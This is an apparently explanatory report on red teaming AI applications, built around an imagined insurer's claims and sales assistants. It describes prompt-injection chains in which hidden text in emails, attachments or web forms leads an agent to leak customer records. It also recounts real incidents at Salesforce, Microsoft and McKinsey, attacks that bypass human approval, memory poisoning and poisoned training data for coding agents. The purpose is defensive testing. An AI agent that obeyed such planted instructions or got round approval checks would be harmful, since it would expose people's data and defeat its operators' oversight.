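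Whether the insurer's control group should list the claims assistant as a key system depends on what the assistant can do. If it only answers customers' questions, and staff could go on paying claims without it, the group might reasonably leave it off. If it can change bank details or approve payments, leaving it off would be hard to defend. Testers follow the whole process behind a service, so they could still get in through an unlisted assistant, perhaps starting with a doctored invoice.

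Testing the live assistant would require the model provider's permission, and the control group may have to tell someone there about the secret test to get it. The provider should also agree not to suspend the live assistant's account during the test, since testers can't avoid that risk by using a separate account.

UK regulators have so far said more about attackers who use AI. In November they published non-binding practices on AI and cyber risk, separately from the consultation. They warned that AI is shortening the time between the discovery of a flaw and its use in an attack, according to Financial News' *UK regulators warn AI is shrinking the time firms have to patch flaws* (2026). The Bank will also include threats from advanced AI in its 2027 operational resilience stress test, as Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026) reports. That test will examine how firms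 would cope with a serious cyber incident, rather than send testers to attack a bank's own AI.

The insurer could learn from a CBEST test whether a particular criminal gang could steal money through the assistant. But if the testers succeed with their second invoice, they will probably move on to the payments system, and the insurer won't know whether the trick works half the time or once in 500 attempts.

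## Deciding who should test an AI system

The testers who reached the home insurer's payments system know how to use a stolen password to move through a network. They may never have tried to persuade a language model to ignore its instructions, or repeated one attack 50 times to see how often it worked. An AI specialist would do both, but might not think to check which account the claims assistant's lookup tool runs under. The insurer can have its existing red team test its AI systems, set up a separate AI team, or put people from both backgrounds on one team. Researchers disagree about which is best, mainly because they disagree about whether AI red teaming is a branch of security.

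### The case for treating it as security work

Sinha and colleagues call AI red teaming a "domain-specific evolution" of cyber red teaming, meaning that it is the same job with extra knowledge added, as when security testers learned to test cloud services. Their main argument is that a team that tests only the model, or only the software around it, isn't imitating a real attacker. A thief who wants customers' files will go through whichever part of the claims assistant is easiest to break.

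They add that parts which are safe separately can be unsafe together, and that engineers can build a secure system from insecure parts by putting the right controls around them. For example, a model that sometimes follows instructions in the text of an invoice may be tolerable if its tools can only read the claim the employee already has open, but it is dangerous if its tools can change bank details. A tester who examines only the model would report the same weakness in both cases.

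An attacker may be able to change what an AI system tells its users without attacking the model, as McKinsey's internal chatbot, Lilli, shows. In March 2026 The Stack, a technology news site, reported that a start-up called Codewall had found 22 entry points to the system that didn't require a login. One had a SQL injection flaw, an old and well-understood mistake that lets an outsider insert commands into a database query. According to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*, this let Codewall's AI agent read and change the live database, which held 46.5 million chat messages and 95 system prompts. An attacker could have rewritten those prompts to change what Lilli told McKinsey's consultants.

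Codewall has an interest in making its discovery sound serious. McKinsey says it fixed the flaw within hours and found no evidence that anyone had accessed client data. The case also reflects badly on conventional testers, because Codewall's founder says McKinsey's own tools and outside penetration tests had missed the flaw for more than two years.

Sinha and colleagues also argue that extending security testers' existing methods and tools would be quicker and cheaper than starting again. Security testers already have rules of engagement, ways of modelling attackers and large shared collections of tools. They also use coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which the finder reports a flaw privately to those who can fix it and agrees when to publish. In 2025, by contrast, the freely available AI testing tools were largely research code that often lacked regular maintenance and ignored most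 of the software around the model. CISA's *AI Red Teaming* had made a similar case in 2024. It placed the practice within software testing, a field with more than 40 years of experience, and urged AI evaluators not to recreate methods that already existed.

### What the published research covers

To support their case, Sinha and colleagues draw on a review that several of them had written earlier. They compare the stages of an engagement mentioned in 99 papers on AI red teaming with those mentioned in 69 papers on cyber red teaming. Besides skipping the planning stage, the AI papers reported no scanning, vulnerability analysis or exploitation of ordinary software. The cyber papers covered the stages better, but none described a team exploiting an AI component, as all 99 AI papers did.

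The comparison counts publications, which may differ greatly from practice. Commercial testers publish few of their engagements, and academics who develop new jailbreaks have no company network to scan. The figure of 99 out of 99 is also less striking than it looks, since a paper about attacking a model would naturally be classified in the AI group.

Still, people learn a trade partly from what others publish. Someone who learned AI red teaming from those 99 papers would know many ways to attack a model but very little about planning an engagement. Someone who learned from the other 69 could plan a good test of the claims assistant but wouldn't know which prompts to enter.

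### The case for separate fields

*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023), published by the security firm Trail of Bits, makes an early version of the opposing case. It distinguishes security, which protects a system from its surroundings, from safety, which protects the surroundings from the system. Under this distinction, people who probe a model for harmful answers are doing safety work, because they want to know what the model might do to others. Khlaaf would call this "boundary or stress testing" and warns that using a security term for it can give a false sense of assurance.

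*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) distinguishes the two fields by whether harm is intentional, using the example of a message sent over a noisy connection. The sender can attach a checksum, a number calculated from the message. If noise damages the message, it no longer matches its checksum and the recipient knows something went wrong. But an attacker can change the message and calculate a new checksum to match. To stop that, the sender needs a code that depends on a secret key.

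In this example, the security tool would also catch accidental damage, but that doesn't hold for the claims assistant. Suppose an honest customer asks whether the policy covers a burst pipe, and the assistant wrongly says yes. Nobody is trying to get in, so a red team that imitates attackers might never ask that question, and the argument about the easiest route in doesn't apply.

Some failures also have no clear bug behind them. When a website shows one customer another's file, a programmer can usually find the missing check and add it. But, as Khlaaf puts it, a machine-learning model's design determines how it learns, not what it learns. If the assistant is less helpful to customers who write in poor English, engineers have no faulty line of code to correct, and the staff may not agree that it is a fault. Such disputes are common. Of the 104 papers that *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* reviewed,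 69 dealt only with harms that people define differently, such as hate speech, and 19 only with harms that nearly everyone recognises, such as leaks of private data. Security testers have no special skill in settling the disputed cases.

People who favour separation also want separate disclosure centres and bug bounties for AI, because the existing ones are often designed for conventional vulnerabilities. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and found that they varied widely in what they accept. Some, for example, take only vulnerabilities, and others only incidents. In March 2026, OpenAI launched a Safety Bug Bounty for problems that pose a real risk of harm but don't meet its criteria for a security vulnerability (OpenAI, 2026).

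Both examples also show how hard it is to separate the fields. OpenAI's safety and security teams sort the reports together and can pass them from one programme to the other. The safety programme covers prompt injections that hijack a user's agent and leak the user's data, which many security testers would consider part of their own work. Longpre and colleagues designed their reporting system to connect existing channels, including long-standing security bodies such as CERT, rather than replace them.

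Connecting them makes sense because one flaw can affect several companies' models. Sinha and colleagues describe a technique that made a model reproduce parts of its training data. OpenAI fixed the problem after researchers reported it, but Google later released models with the same weakness.

The last argument for separation is that AI is changing quickly, and applying the habits of cyber security to it now could impose the wrong structure. Sinha and colleagues reply that cyber red teaming has already expanded to cover the internet, cloud services and connected devices. Those precedents are encouraging, although in each the main job was still to keep intruders out.

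The two sides are partly answering different questions. Sinha and colleagues are right about tests that involve an attacker, and the insurer shouldn't have one team attack the model while another attacks the software around it. Khlaaf is right that much can go wrong with an assistant without an attacker, and the people who check for these problems need to understand insurance better than hacking. The insurer could divide the work this way as long as the two groups share their findings, because, as Lin and colleagues point out, attackers can exploit safety flaws. For example, if the claims staff notice that the assistant tends to agree with anyone who sounds confident, the red team should try presenting a fraudulent claim confidently.

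### Testing the plan as well as the model

Majumdar and colleagues think AI red teaming focuses too much on how models behave and neglects the systems and societies in which people use them. Companies typically test something they have already built, when it is too late to question whether they should have built it that way.

One proposal is to red team at several levels. Micro-level red teaming probes the model. Macro-level red teaming covers the whole system from first idea to retirement, including its design, data and maintenance. A meta level concerns how the technology, people and organisation affect one another over time.

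Before any design work, macro-level reviewers at the insurer might ask what the assistant must never do. Later they might ask which customers are missing from the old claims used to test it, and what will happen to the stored conversations when the insurer replaces the assistant. A meta-level question would be whether claims handlers still read the invoices properly after six months of relying on summaries, which testers could not learn by typing prompts into the assistant.

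These are sensible questions, but Majumdar and colleagues report no trial of their framework, so nobody knows whether companies that use it find more problems. They also acknowledge that cyber security practices may not transfer to systems that behave unpredictably and depend so heavily on their social setting. Cost is another difficulty, because a red team that reviews everything from the business case to the deletion of data would do much of the work of auditors and risk managers at a tester's daily rate. The insurer could get a good part of the benefit from a half-day meeting with a lawyer, a claims manager and one tester before the design is final.

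### The charge of "security theater"

In January 2024, *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* asked whether red teaming was a show to reassure regulators. It examined six exercises, most of them run by AI developers, and found that the choice of team affected the results. Crowdworkers had about 30 to 50 minutes per task and tended to pick harms that were easy to produce. Teams of chosen experts had more time and explored risks in more depth. In other exercises, language models carried out the attacks and mainly found the kinds of offensive reply that the scoring software had learned to recognise from existing datasets.

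All six exercises uncovered harmful behaviour, including some that more systematic methods seemed to have missed, but none led the developer to withhold the model. One reason, the paper suggests, is that an in-house team has conflicting interests and may never recommend blocking a release, while outsiders who might recommend it have no power to block one. The paper concludes that offering red teaming as an answer to every concern about AI safety "verges on security theater".

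Some of this is now out of date. Buyers can use OWASP's criteria to judge suppliers, and people who find flaws have more places to report them, though these are poorly connected. Testing has also become far more automated. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up with the same lead author, reviewed 228 exercises and methods, of which 190 were automated.

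Red teaming still lacks common standards. Instructions to testers range from a single sentence to more than 500 words, and some published reports mention red teaming without describing the instructions. The wording of the instructions can change the result. Feffer and colleagues rewrote five real sets of instructions to cover three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, which made 45 versions. An AI attacker then produced 100 attacks from each version and tried them on five models, for 22,500 attacks in all.

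Very general and very specific descriptions of the harm both led to more successful attacks than descriptions in between. Instructions with examples also did better, but those that defined the harm did worse. A model carried out these attacks, so human testers might respond differently. Even so, a company comparing two teams' results should first check that both had the same instructions. The insurer still needs a definition of failure, but it could try giving the full definition to the people who judge the transcripts and a shorter one to the people who write the attacks.

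### What carries over, stage by stage

This table combines the recommendations of Sinha and colleagues with the insurer's experience so far.

| Stage | Carries over unchanged | Needs adapting | New |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | Written rules, named contacts, stop conditions | Permission must also come from the model provider | Deciding whether to test for harms that involve no attacker |
| Choosing an attacker to imitate | Setting out the attacker's goal, resources and likely methods | Including people with no technical skill, such as a dishonest builder | Treating an agent that acts against its owner's wishes as a possible insider threat |
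| Reconnaissance | Looking for exposed servers and leaked documents | Finding out which model, documents and tools the application uses | Learning about the system by questioning the assistant itself |
| Scanning | Checking servers and websites for known weaknesses | Connecting AI testing tools to the ordinary ones | Running collections of known jailbreaks and injections |
| Breaking in | Testing logins, permissions and interfaces | Using the skills of social engineering on a model | Repeating an attack to learn how often it works |
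| Reaching the objective | Following permissions from one system to the next | Tracing the account behind each of the assistant's tools | Following one planted instruction through an agent's later actions |
| Reporting | A timeline, evidence and an account of the damage | Recording the model's version, its settings and the whole conversation | Giving a success rate, and asking specialists how serious a harmful answer is |
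| Fixing | An owner and a deadline for each problem, then a retest | Retesting with many attempts instead of one | Limiting what the assistant can do when nobody can fix the underlying flaw |

Security methods largely carry over to most of the stages missing from the 99 AI papers, so an AI team can fill much of the gap by borrowing a security team's templates and having an experienced lead run its first few engagements. A security team has more to learn, because the new work includes statistics and judgements about harm as well as new attacks. Forrester calls it an enormous shift for penetration testers to go from "found it, fix it" to reporting risk as a probability.

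### Staffing a test of the claims assistant

Suppose the insurer wants the assistant to approve claims under £500 without a human check. It now has its own small red team, but nobody on it has tested a model. The insurer plans a four-week test with a mixed team. The test will cover safety and security, as Microsoft's red teaming does in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025). The days are illustrative.

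| Person | Comes from | Days | Main job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement lead | Red team | 20 | Agree the rules, keep the log, write the report |
| Application tester | Red team | 15 | Test logins, interfaces and the accounts behind the tools |
| AI tester | Outside firm | 15 | Try injections and jailbreaks, and measure how often they work |
| Claims specialist | Claims department | 5 | Judge whether answers and approvals are wrong, and what they would cost |
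| Fraud investigator | Fraud department | 2 | Explain how dishonest customers and builders operate |
| Psychologist | Outside | 2 | Define a harmful reply to someone distressed after a fire or burglary |
| Speakers of customers' other languages | Outside | 3 | Repeat the most important tests in those languages |

That comes to 62 days, including 20 by paid outsiders, who would cost £32,000 at £1,600 a day. The insurer includes the language speakers because, as Majumdar and colleagues note, most testing still takes place in English. It doesn't need a virologist or a chemist, because the model's developer is better placed to test whether the model could help someone make a weapon, and the insurer can ask for the results.

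The fraud investigator may be the most useful person on the list for the time spent. The investigator knows that people often split one large claim into several small ones, which is an obvious thing to try against a £500 limit. A tester without that knowledge could spend a week inventing elaborate tricks instead.

According to *PersonaTeaming* (2026), companies increasingly involve product managers, policy analysts and other specialists in red teaming, though these specialists may not know the terms for attacks on models. The lead should therefore write their instructions in plain language. The application tester and the AI tester should sit together and swap tasks for a day or two each week. Otherwise the insurer will lose the AI tester's knowledge when the contract ends and have to pay for it again.

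The team also needs support from someone senior. *Organization Matters* (2025), an interview study, describes a government project in which six junior testers faced 17 senior engineers, and managers elsewhere who gradually gave all the testing of pornographic content to women, whom they considered less likely to quit. At the insurer, the lead should report to the head of risk, who can delay the launch and isn't judged on meeting its date. That partly answers the 2024 criticism that in-house teams can't stop a release. The head of risk should also check who gets the unpleasant work. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) recommends more secure employment for testers and a routine for stepping out of character after a session, which would suit testers who play desperate customers.

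The mix of testers should change with the product. If the insurer launches a chatbot that only explains policy wordings and can't reach customer data, wrong answers are the main danger, so the claims specialist should lead and the application tester may need only a few days. If it launches an agent that pays builders directly, the red team should lead. The insurer could hire its own AI tester once it has enough AI products to keep one busy. A separate AI team makes more sense for a company that trains its own models, because it has model weights to protect, dangerous capabilities to check for, and enough work to employ the specialists an insurer needs for two days a year.

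## Testing an AI application as a whole system

It's usually better for a mixed team of security and AI testers to map the application first, then follow each plausible attack from the attacker's first message to the resulting damage. If the team starts by typing hostile prompts, it can spend days getting a model to say strange things without learning whether anyone could steal data.

Suppose the home insurer also sells policies to landlords, and its sales team is about to get an AI assistant. Landlords and brokers email the team, often attaching a list of properties. The assistant summarises each message, looks up customer records, searches the policy documents and sends replies.

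### Mapping the assistant, then attacking it

Testers start by listing the system's components, including the ones people forget, such as plug-ins from other companies, the program that opens attachments, any memory the assistant keeps between conversations, and the descriptions that tell the model what each tool is for. The model acts on these descriptions, so anyone who can edit one can change the assistant's behaviour without touching its code. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) recommends treating tool descriptions as code. It also reports that people found 336 malicious plug-ins, some of which stole passwords, in the marketplace for OpenClaw, an open-source agent launched in January 2026.

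Next, the testers mark every place where an outsider's text can reach the model. Emails and attachments are obvious, but the customer database is easier to miss. Its "notes" field includes whatever people typed into the insurer's website when they asked for a quote, and engineers may trust that text because it comes from the company's own database.

The testers then work out what the model can read and do, and under whose account:

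| Part | Who can put text there | Account the assistant uses | What that account allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales mailbox | Anyone | Shared mailbox account | Read every message, send to any address |
| Policy documents | Product staff | Search account | Read all documents |
| Customer records | Staff, and anyone who fills in the web form | One service account for the whole sales team | Read all 60,000 records, change contact details |

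A salesperson at the insurer can open the records of about 400 landlords. The assistant's service account can open all 60,000, so an outsider who takes control of the assistant can reach far more records than the salesperson using it. The assistant's ability to change things also matters. In Tenable's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk* (2025), researchers used prompt injection to make a test agent leak credit card details and book a trip for $0.

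Once the map is finished, the red team chooses which attacker to imitate. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* recommends starting from a possible real-world harm and working backwards to the ways of causing it. One serious harm for the insurer would be losing its customer list. A rival broker would want the names and renewal dates on it. The broker has no login but can email the sales team. A salesperson about to join that rival does have a login, so the red team should test that case separately.

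The testers then try the chains. *Governing Execution Risk in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) takes a "trajectory-level" approach, which examines an agent's whole sequence of actions. A reply that looks harmless may follow a lookup that should never have happened. The team needs to run each attack several times, because the model's behaviour varies.

A red team can also test the rest of the system without the model. It replaces the model with a short script that requests whatever an attacker would want, such as every landlord's record, and checks which requests the tools carry out. This is a kind of assumed breach, in which the team assumes the attacker has already fooled the model. The results are easier to interpret because ordinary software usually behaves the same way each time.

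Finally, the testers record the impact. For example, they might report that anyone who can email the sales team can get the name, address and renewal date of any of 60,000 customers, once an employee asks for a routine summary. That is more useful to the head of sales than "The model followed instructions in a PDF." The testers should prove the finding with invented records.

### From a hostile document to a data leak

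The rival broker poses as a landlord and sends the sales team a long list of properties. The document includes a message to the assistant. When a salesperson asks for a summary, the assistant reads the whole document, and the model treats the message as part of its task. The assistant looks up other landlords' records and emails them to the broker, while the salesperson sees a normal summary.

The broker needs every link in that chain to hold, so the insurer has several chances to break it:

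| Link | Control that can break it | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The document reaches the assistant | Keep attachments from unknown senders away from the assistant until an employee has checked them | The employee sees an ordinary list of properties and lets it through |
| The assistant reads text that people can't see | Give the assistant only the text that an employee would see | The broker puts the text in plain sight on page 40 |
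| The model obeys the text | Label outside text as untrusted, and choose a model trained not to take orders from it | The model still obeys some of the time |
| The assistant looks up other landlords | Have the lookup tool open only the record of the customer the employee has selected | The broker can still go after that one record |
| The assistant sends the records out | Allow replies only to the address on the selected customer's record, and block links and images that contact outside servers | An approved address or website falls into the wrong hands |
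| Nobody notices | Ask an employee to approve unusual emails, and raise an alert when the assistant opens many records | The employee approves without reading, or the broker takes a few records at a time |

The controls on lookups and outgoing mail are the strongest, because ordinary software can enforce them even when the model has followed the broker's instructions. They work only if the employee selects the customer on a screen that the model can't change. If the model chooses the customer, the broker can write text instructing it to choose a different one.

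These two controls also cover some of each other's gaps. Suppose the broker forges a real landlord's address and the salesperson selects that landlord. The lookup tool will open the record, but the reply will go to the real landlord.

A Microsoft demonstration gives some idea of how much a check on lookups can help. Darth Sahara's Russian news report *Microsoft открыла инструмент, который находит дыры и риски в ИИ-агентах* (2026) describes the company's test of a billing agent that was supposed to serve one customer's account at a time. In 12 of 40 relevant conversations (30%), the agent improperly gave out a customer's full record. Microsoft then added a check that blocked any tool request for a different account and reran the same tests. The failure rate fell to 5.9%, and the agent refused no legitimate requests.

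This was Microsoft's demonstration of its own tool. The second figure doesn't correspond to a whole number of conversations out of 40, so the two runs probably had different totals. A check that blocks every wrong account should have left no failures of this kind, and the report doesn't explain the ones that remained. If the insurer got this result, its testers should read the failed conversations before anyone calls the problem fixed.

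Limiting lookups would block some legitimate questions, such as a salesperson asking which landlords have policies that expire in March. The insurer could provide a separate assistant for such questions that searches all the records but can't send email or read text from outsiders, including the notes field. Neither assistant would then have everything the broker needs.

Microsoft's AI red team reports that bypassing human approval was the most consistently successful kind of attack in a year of testing agents. Microsoft recommends building the approval request from the action itself rather than from the agent's description of it. At the insurer, the salesperson should see "send 300 customer records to this address", generated by ordinary software, instead of the model's "send the landlord a summary".

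### Salesforce and Microsoft, April 2026

The broker is imaginary, but researchers have found the same weakness in real products. *Microsoft and Salesforce Patch AI Agent Flaws That Could Leak Sensitive Data* (Security Boulevard, April 2026) described a flaw in Agentforce, Salesforce's system for building agents that work with customer data. A public form for sales enquiries accepted any text from people who hadn't logged in. An agent could treat instructions in that text as trusted and email out the details of other sales prospects.

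A similar flaw, rated 7.5 out of 10 for severity, affected Microsoft's Copilot Studio. Text in a form could make an agent send customer data to an attacker's email address. Capsule Security found both flaws, and both companies issued fixes, according to OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026).

Salesforce had already patched a similar flaw the previous September. The security firm Noma had put hostile text in the description field of a sales form, according to Salesforce Ben, a news site for Salesforce users. The text stayed in the database until an employee asked the agent about the enquiry. The data then left through a web domain on Salesforce's list of trusted addresses. The domain's registration had expired, so anyone could have bought it for as little as $5, according to The Hacker News' *Salesforce Patches Critical ForcedLeak* (2025).

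In both Salesforce cases, the text came in through a public sales form, but the data left through a web domain in one and by email in the other. Blocking one route wouldn't have blocked the other. A retest of the insurer's assistant should therefore try every way of sending data out, including those the original attack didn't use.

### ATLAS and the OWASP lists

The team can only use the insurer's map to identify attacks that somebody on the team can imagine. Public catalogues help the team notice what it has left out.

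MITRE ATLAS is a counterpart to ATT&CK for systems that contain AI. Like ATT&CK, it divides attacks into tactics and techniques, such as "LLM prompt injection" (AML.T0051), and it adds defences and case studies. ATLAS had 16 tactics and 84 techniques by November 2025, according to Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained*. It has since grown, and *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that a project with companies including JPMorganChase, Lloyds and Microsoft added more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques. Users can now filter techniques by maturity, so a team with little time can separate established threats from emerging ones. MITRE updates ATLAS every month, so testers should note which version they used.

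ATLAS can also help a company decide what to fix. MITRE matched incidents involving OpenClaw to ATLAS and looked for techniques that attackers repeatedly relied on (Sundar, 2026, *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques*). These techniques are choke points among attack methods, much as the backup account's reset permission was among the routes through the insurer's network.

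An application test also needs ATT&CK, because an attacker may never interact with the model. The two catalogues now overlap a little because the October 2026 version of ATT&CK added techniques that involve AI (MITRE, *Updates*, 2026).

OWASP's lists are shorter and rank risks instead of describing attackers' methods. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* gives the 2026 list for applications built on language models. This table adds a test for the sales assistant and a rough judgement of whether narrower permissions would reduce the harm.

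| OWASP risk, 2026 | A test for the sales assistant | Would narrower permissions help? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Prompt injection | Put instructions in an attachment and see whether the assistant acts on them | Yes |
| 2. Sensitive information disclosure | Ask for another landlord's record | Yes |
| 3. Excessive agency | Look for powers it doesn't need, such as changing contact details | Yes |
| 4. Supply chain | Check who can change the plug-ins and tool descriptions | Partly |
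| 5. Data and model poisoning | Add a false policy document to the test copy and see whether it changes the answers | Partly |
| 6. Unbounded consumption | See whether one email can run up a large bill | No |
| 7. Misinformation | Ask about damage that the policy excludes | No |
| 8. Hidden context exposure | Ask the assistant for its instructions, and check them for passwords | Partly |
| 9. Vector and embedding weaknesses | Try to find one customer's documents through a search made for another | Yes |
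| 10. Improper output handling | See whether a reply can make the email program contact an outside server | No |

According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a vote among practitioners counted for three-quarters of OWASP's 2026 ranking, and incidents from public vulnerability databases counted for a quarter. OWASP collected 7,714 incidents, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify.

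The most useful disagreements between the practitioner vote and the incident data were about prompt injection and misinformation. Practitioners ranked prompt injection first, but on the incident data alone it would have dropped out of the top ten. OWASP attributes this to a "defense effect", meaning that companies work so hard to stop prompt injection that few successful attacks reach the incident databases. That may be true, but the count would also be low if companies rarely reported attacks on applications they had built for themselves. Practitioners ranked misinformation near the bottom, but it was near the top in the incident data, which is a good reason for the insurer to test whether its assistant promises cover that a policy excludes.

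OWASP (2025) released a separate list of risks for agents in December 2025, with input from more than 100 researchers and practitioners. The risks include attackers hijacking an agent's behaviour, misusing its tools and abusing its identity and privileges. Auth0's *Why Your AI Agents Need an Identity Layer* (2026) also highlights insecure communication between agents. Invicti explains that OWASP's original list treats the model as a component of an application, while the newer list treats it as an actor with tools and memory. The sales assistant sends emails by itself, so its testers need both lists.

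These lists are most useful after mapping. If the team starts with the ten risks, it may write one test for each and stop, even though the sales assistant has at least three routes for prompt injection: the email, the attachment and the web form. The team can check each list at the end, add anything it missed, and record why it left out the rest.

### Microsoft's 100 products

The most detailed public account of this work is Microsoft's *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, published in January 2025. It draws on more than 80 operations since 2021 by the company's AI red team, which dates from 2018. Some of the products were models on their own, and others were applications with a model inside, such as copilots and plug-ins, which the team calls systems. In 2021 the team mostly looked for security flaws, but later operations increasingly tested for harmful content as well.

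The team describes each problem in five parts: the system, the actor, the attack methods, the weakness and the impact. The methods carry ATT&CK or ATLAS labels where possible. The actor need not be an attacker, so the same form works for two very different cases:

| | Video-processing application | Chatbot and a distressed user |
|---|---|---|
| System | An application that uses generative AI to process videos | A chatbot built on a language model |
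| Actor | An attacker | Someone who is grieving or thinking about self-harm |
| Methods | Scan the services, then upload a specially made video file | Role-play long conversations in which the user is in distress |
| Weakness | An outdated program for handling video | Poor safety training |
| Impact | The attacker gains access to internal systems | The replies could harm the user's mental health |

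In the video case, the application used an old version of FFmpeg, a widely used free program for handling video. That version allowed server-side request forgery, in which an attacker makes a server send requests to other machines. An outsider could upload a crafted file and get the service to return details of internal resources they couldn't reach directly. The product team updated FFmpeg and moved it to an isolated environment without network access. A tester who only typed prompts would have missed the flaw because it was in FFmpeg, not the model.

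In the chatbot case, Microsoft's testers played several kinds of user rather than an attacker, including one who had lost a loved one and one who wanted mental health advice. They worked with experts in psychology, sociology and medicine on guidelines for telling acceptable replies from risky ones. The study doesn't report how the chatbots did, so the case mainly shows how to set up such a test. The insurer could use the same approach for its claims assistant, since some people who write to it will have just lost their homes.

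The study also argues that harmful content is probably worse when an ordinary user comes across it by accident than when an attacker works to produce it. That seems right for the insurer, because a prankster who gets the assistant to write something cruel expects it, while a customer who has just had a fire does not.

Simple attacks often worked as well as methods that calculate the best input mathematically, and sometimes better. Those methods usually need full access to the model, which few commercial products allow. In one operation, the testers wrote all their prompts by hand. They learned the names of a system's internal functions by writing prompts in a language that is rare in training data. They then used an indirect prompt injection to make the model write a script that called those functions, and ran the script to extract private user data.

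A better model can also bring new weaknesses. In tests of Microsoft's Phi-3 models, larger models were generally better at following instructions, which may make them easier to jailbreak. They can also decode text that a smaller model can't, so attackers have another way to disguise instructions. The insurer should therefore repeat its tests when the provider replaces the model, even if nothing else changes.

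Microsoft wrote the study about its own products and chose five cases from more than 80 operations. The study doesn't include how many operations found each kind of problem, so readers can't tell from it whether ordinary software flaws or prompt injections cause more trouble.

### What the team has published since

Microsoft's red team has since concentrated on agents. In April 2025 it published a classification of the ways agents fail, announced in *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025). The first version relied heavily on interviews and predictions of attacks. The June 2026 update draws on a year of tests on working agents and adds seven kinds of failure.

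Several attacks on AI applications would be hard to find by checking one reply at a time. For example, an attacker can plant misleading information early in a long session that leads the agent to make a bad decision much later, even though no single step looks suspicious. In systems with several agents, an agent controlled by an attacker can claim more authority than it has, and the others may accept the claim. Agents that operate a computer through its screen can pick up instructions from an image that looks harmless to a person.

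The testers also found that indirect prompt injection remained the most reliable way in. They often combined it with an attack on the agent's memory. If the sales assistant saves a hostile instruction as a note to itself, the instruction can affect later conversations even after the insurer has deleted the original email. Many of the most damaging attacks began with details of the system's design, which the testers often got by asking for them. The findings describe the success frequency of some attacks as "high" or "very high" without giving counts, so they are more useful for choosing tests than for estimating risk.

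In July 2026 the company launched the External Red Team Alliance, which brings in universities, independent researchers and regional experts (Siva Kumar (2026), in *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming*). The 2025 study found that the safety training of Phi-3.5 models carried over surprisingly well from English to Chinese, Spanish and Dutch. The alliance could help test whether this holds for languages with less training data, which the study left open.

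*Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, November 2026) describes how an attacker can compromise the supply chain for coding agents by poisoning a training dataset or a saved copy of a model, so that the agent later runs malicious code. The insurer rents a finished model, so the model's provider has to deal with most of this risk. If the insurer later downloads a model and trains it on its own sales emails, its testers will need to check where the model and the data came from.

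### Does it all come down to identity and access?

Van Tuyl argues that most of the risk in companies' AI systems comes from familiar security failures, which matter more because the systems have wider access and more autonomy. Companies want quick results from AI, so they connect it to everything and stop asking whether each connection needs so much access. Van Tuyl suggests starting with four questions: what identity the system has, what it can read, what it can do, and what happens when someone abuses that access.

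One of Van Tuyl's examples is the attack on Salesloft Drift, a chatbot connected to other companies' systems. The attackers broke into one environment, found credentials there, and stole the tokens that gave the chatbot its access. They then used the tokens to reach further systems and data.

Other evidence supports the claim. The flaw in McKinsey's chatbot was an old database mistake. Excessive agency, which is largely a permissions problem, rose from sixth to third on OWASP's list, and the incident data supported the higher ranking. Restricting what the sales assistant's lookup tool can open protects the customer list more than any change to the model's instructions.

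SpecterOps sells attack-path software, so it has a commercial reason to make this argument. Van Tuyl also relies on experience and gives no count of findings by type. Microsoft's five cases are also inconclusive. Only one, the video application, involved an ordinary security flaw, but the team picked the cases to illustrate its lessons, and some tested a model on its own.

Going by the rough judgements in the OWASP table, narrower permissions would clearly help with four of the ten risks and partly help with three more. They wouldn't help much with the other three, including misinformation. For example, an assistant can wrongly promise cover even when it uses the right account, opens the right record and replies to the right person.

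Microsoft's test of an image generator for gender bias is an even clearer exception, because perfect control over the generator's access wouldn't have changed the pictures it produced. The testers asked for pictures of people such as a secretary and a boss without mentioning gender. They sent each prompt 50 times and labelled the people in the pictures by hand.

Van Tuyl acknowledges that AI brings its own risks and says that testing for bias and safety matters. SpecterOps includes model evaluations in the AI red-team engagements it sells, so the firm doesn't treat permissions as the whole job. The claim is best read as advice about where to look first in a company's AI application, and it is good advice for the sales assistant. The testers could review the permissions in a day or two, before writing any hostile prompts, and would probably find the service account that can read all 60,000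 records.

After that, the insurer should spend some of the remaining time testing for wrong answers. It could ask an experienced underwriter to write 50 questions about things landlords often misunderstand, then check the assistant's replies against the policy documents. If too many are wrong, the insurer can take away the assistant's ability to send email and have it write drafts instead, so that a salesperson has a chance to catch the mistakes.

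## Measuring how often a model fails

A penetration tester usually needs to break into a web server only once to show that it is vulnerable, because the same steps will work again. Language models are less consistent. Suppose the home insurer's testers email the sales assistant a property list containing a hostile instruction. The assistant ignores the instruction six times, but when the testers send the same file a seventh time, it emails out another landlord's record. The results differ only by chance, because a model usually picks its words partly at random. The testers therefore have to report how often the attack succeeds, since saying only that it "works" or "fails" would tell the insurer little.

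*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* notes that when a prompt produces one harmful reply, testers may not know how likely the prompt is to do so again, or which similar prompts would too.

One successful attack can still be enough to act on. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that testers often only want to show that a failure is possible. If the sales assistant leaks one record, the insurer should restrict the lookup tool whether the rate is 2% or 20%. The insurer needs to know the rate when it compares two models, checks a fix or decides whether to accept a risk that it can't remove.

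### What an attack success rate counts

The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which an attack achieves its defined goal. If three of 100 hostile emails produce a leak, the rate is 3%, although a sample that small is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 0.6% to 8.5% (the 95% confidence interval). The figure means little until the testers have fixed five things:

| What to fix | For the sales assistant | What could distort the rate |
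|---|---|---|
| Goal | Any detail of another landlord's record reaches an outside address | Counting replies that merely mention the hostile instruction |
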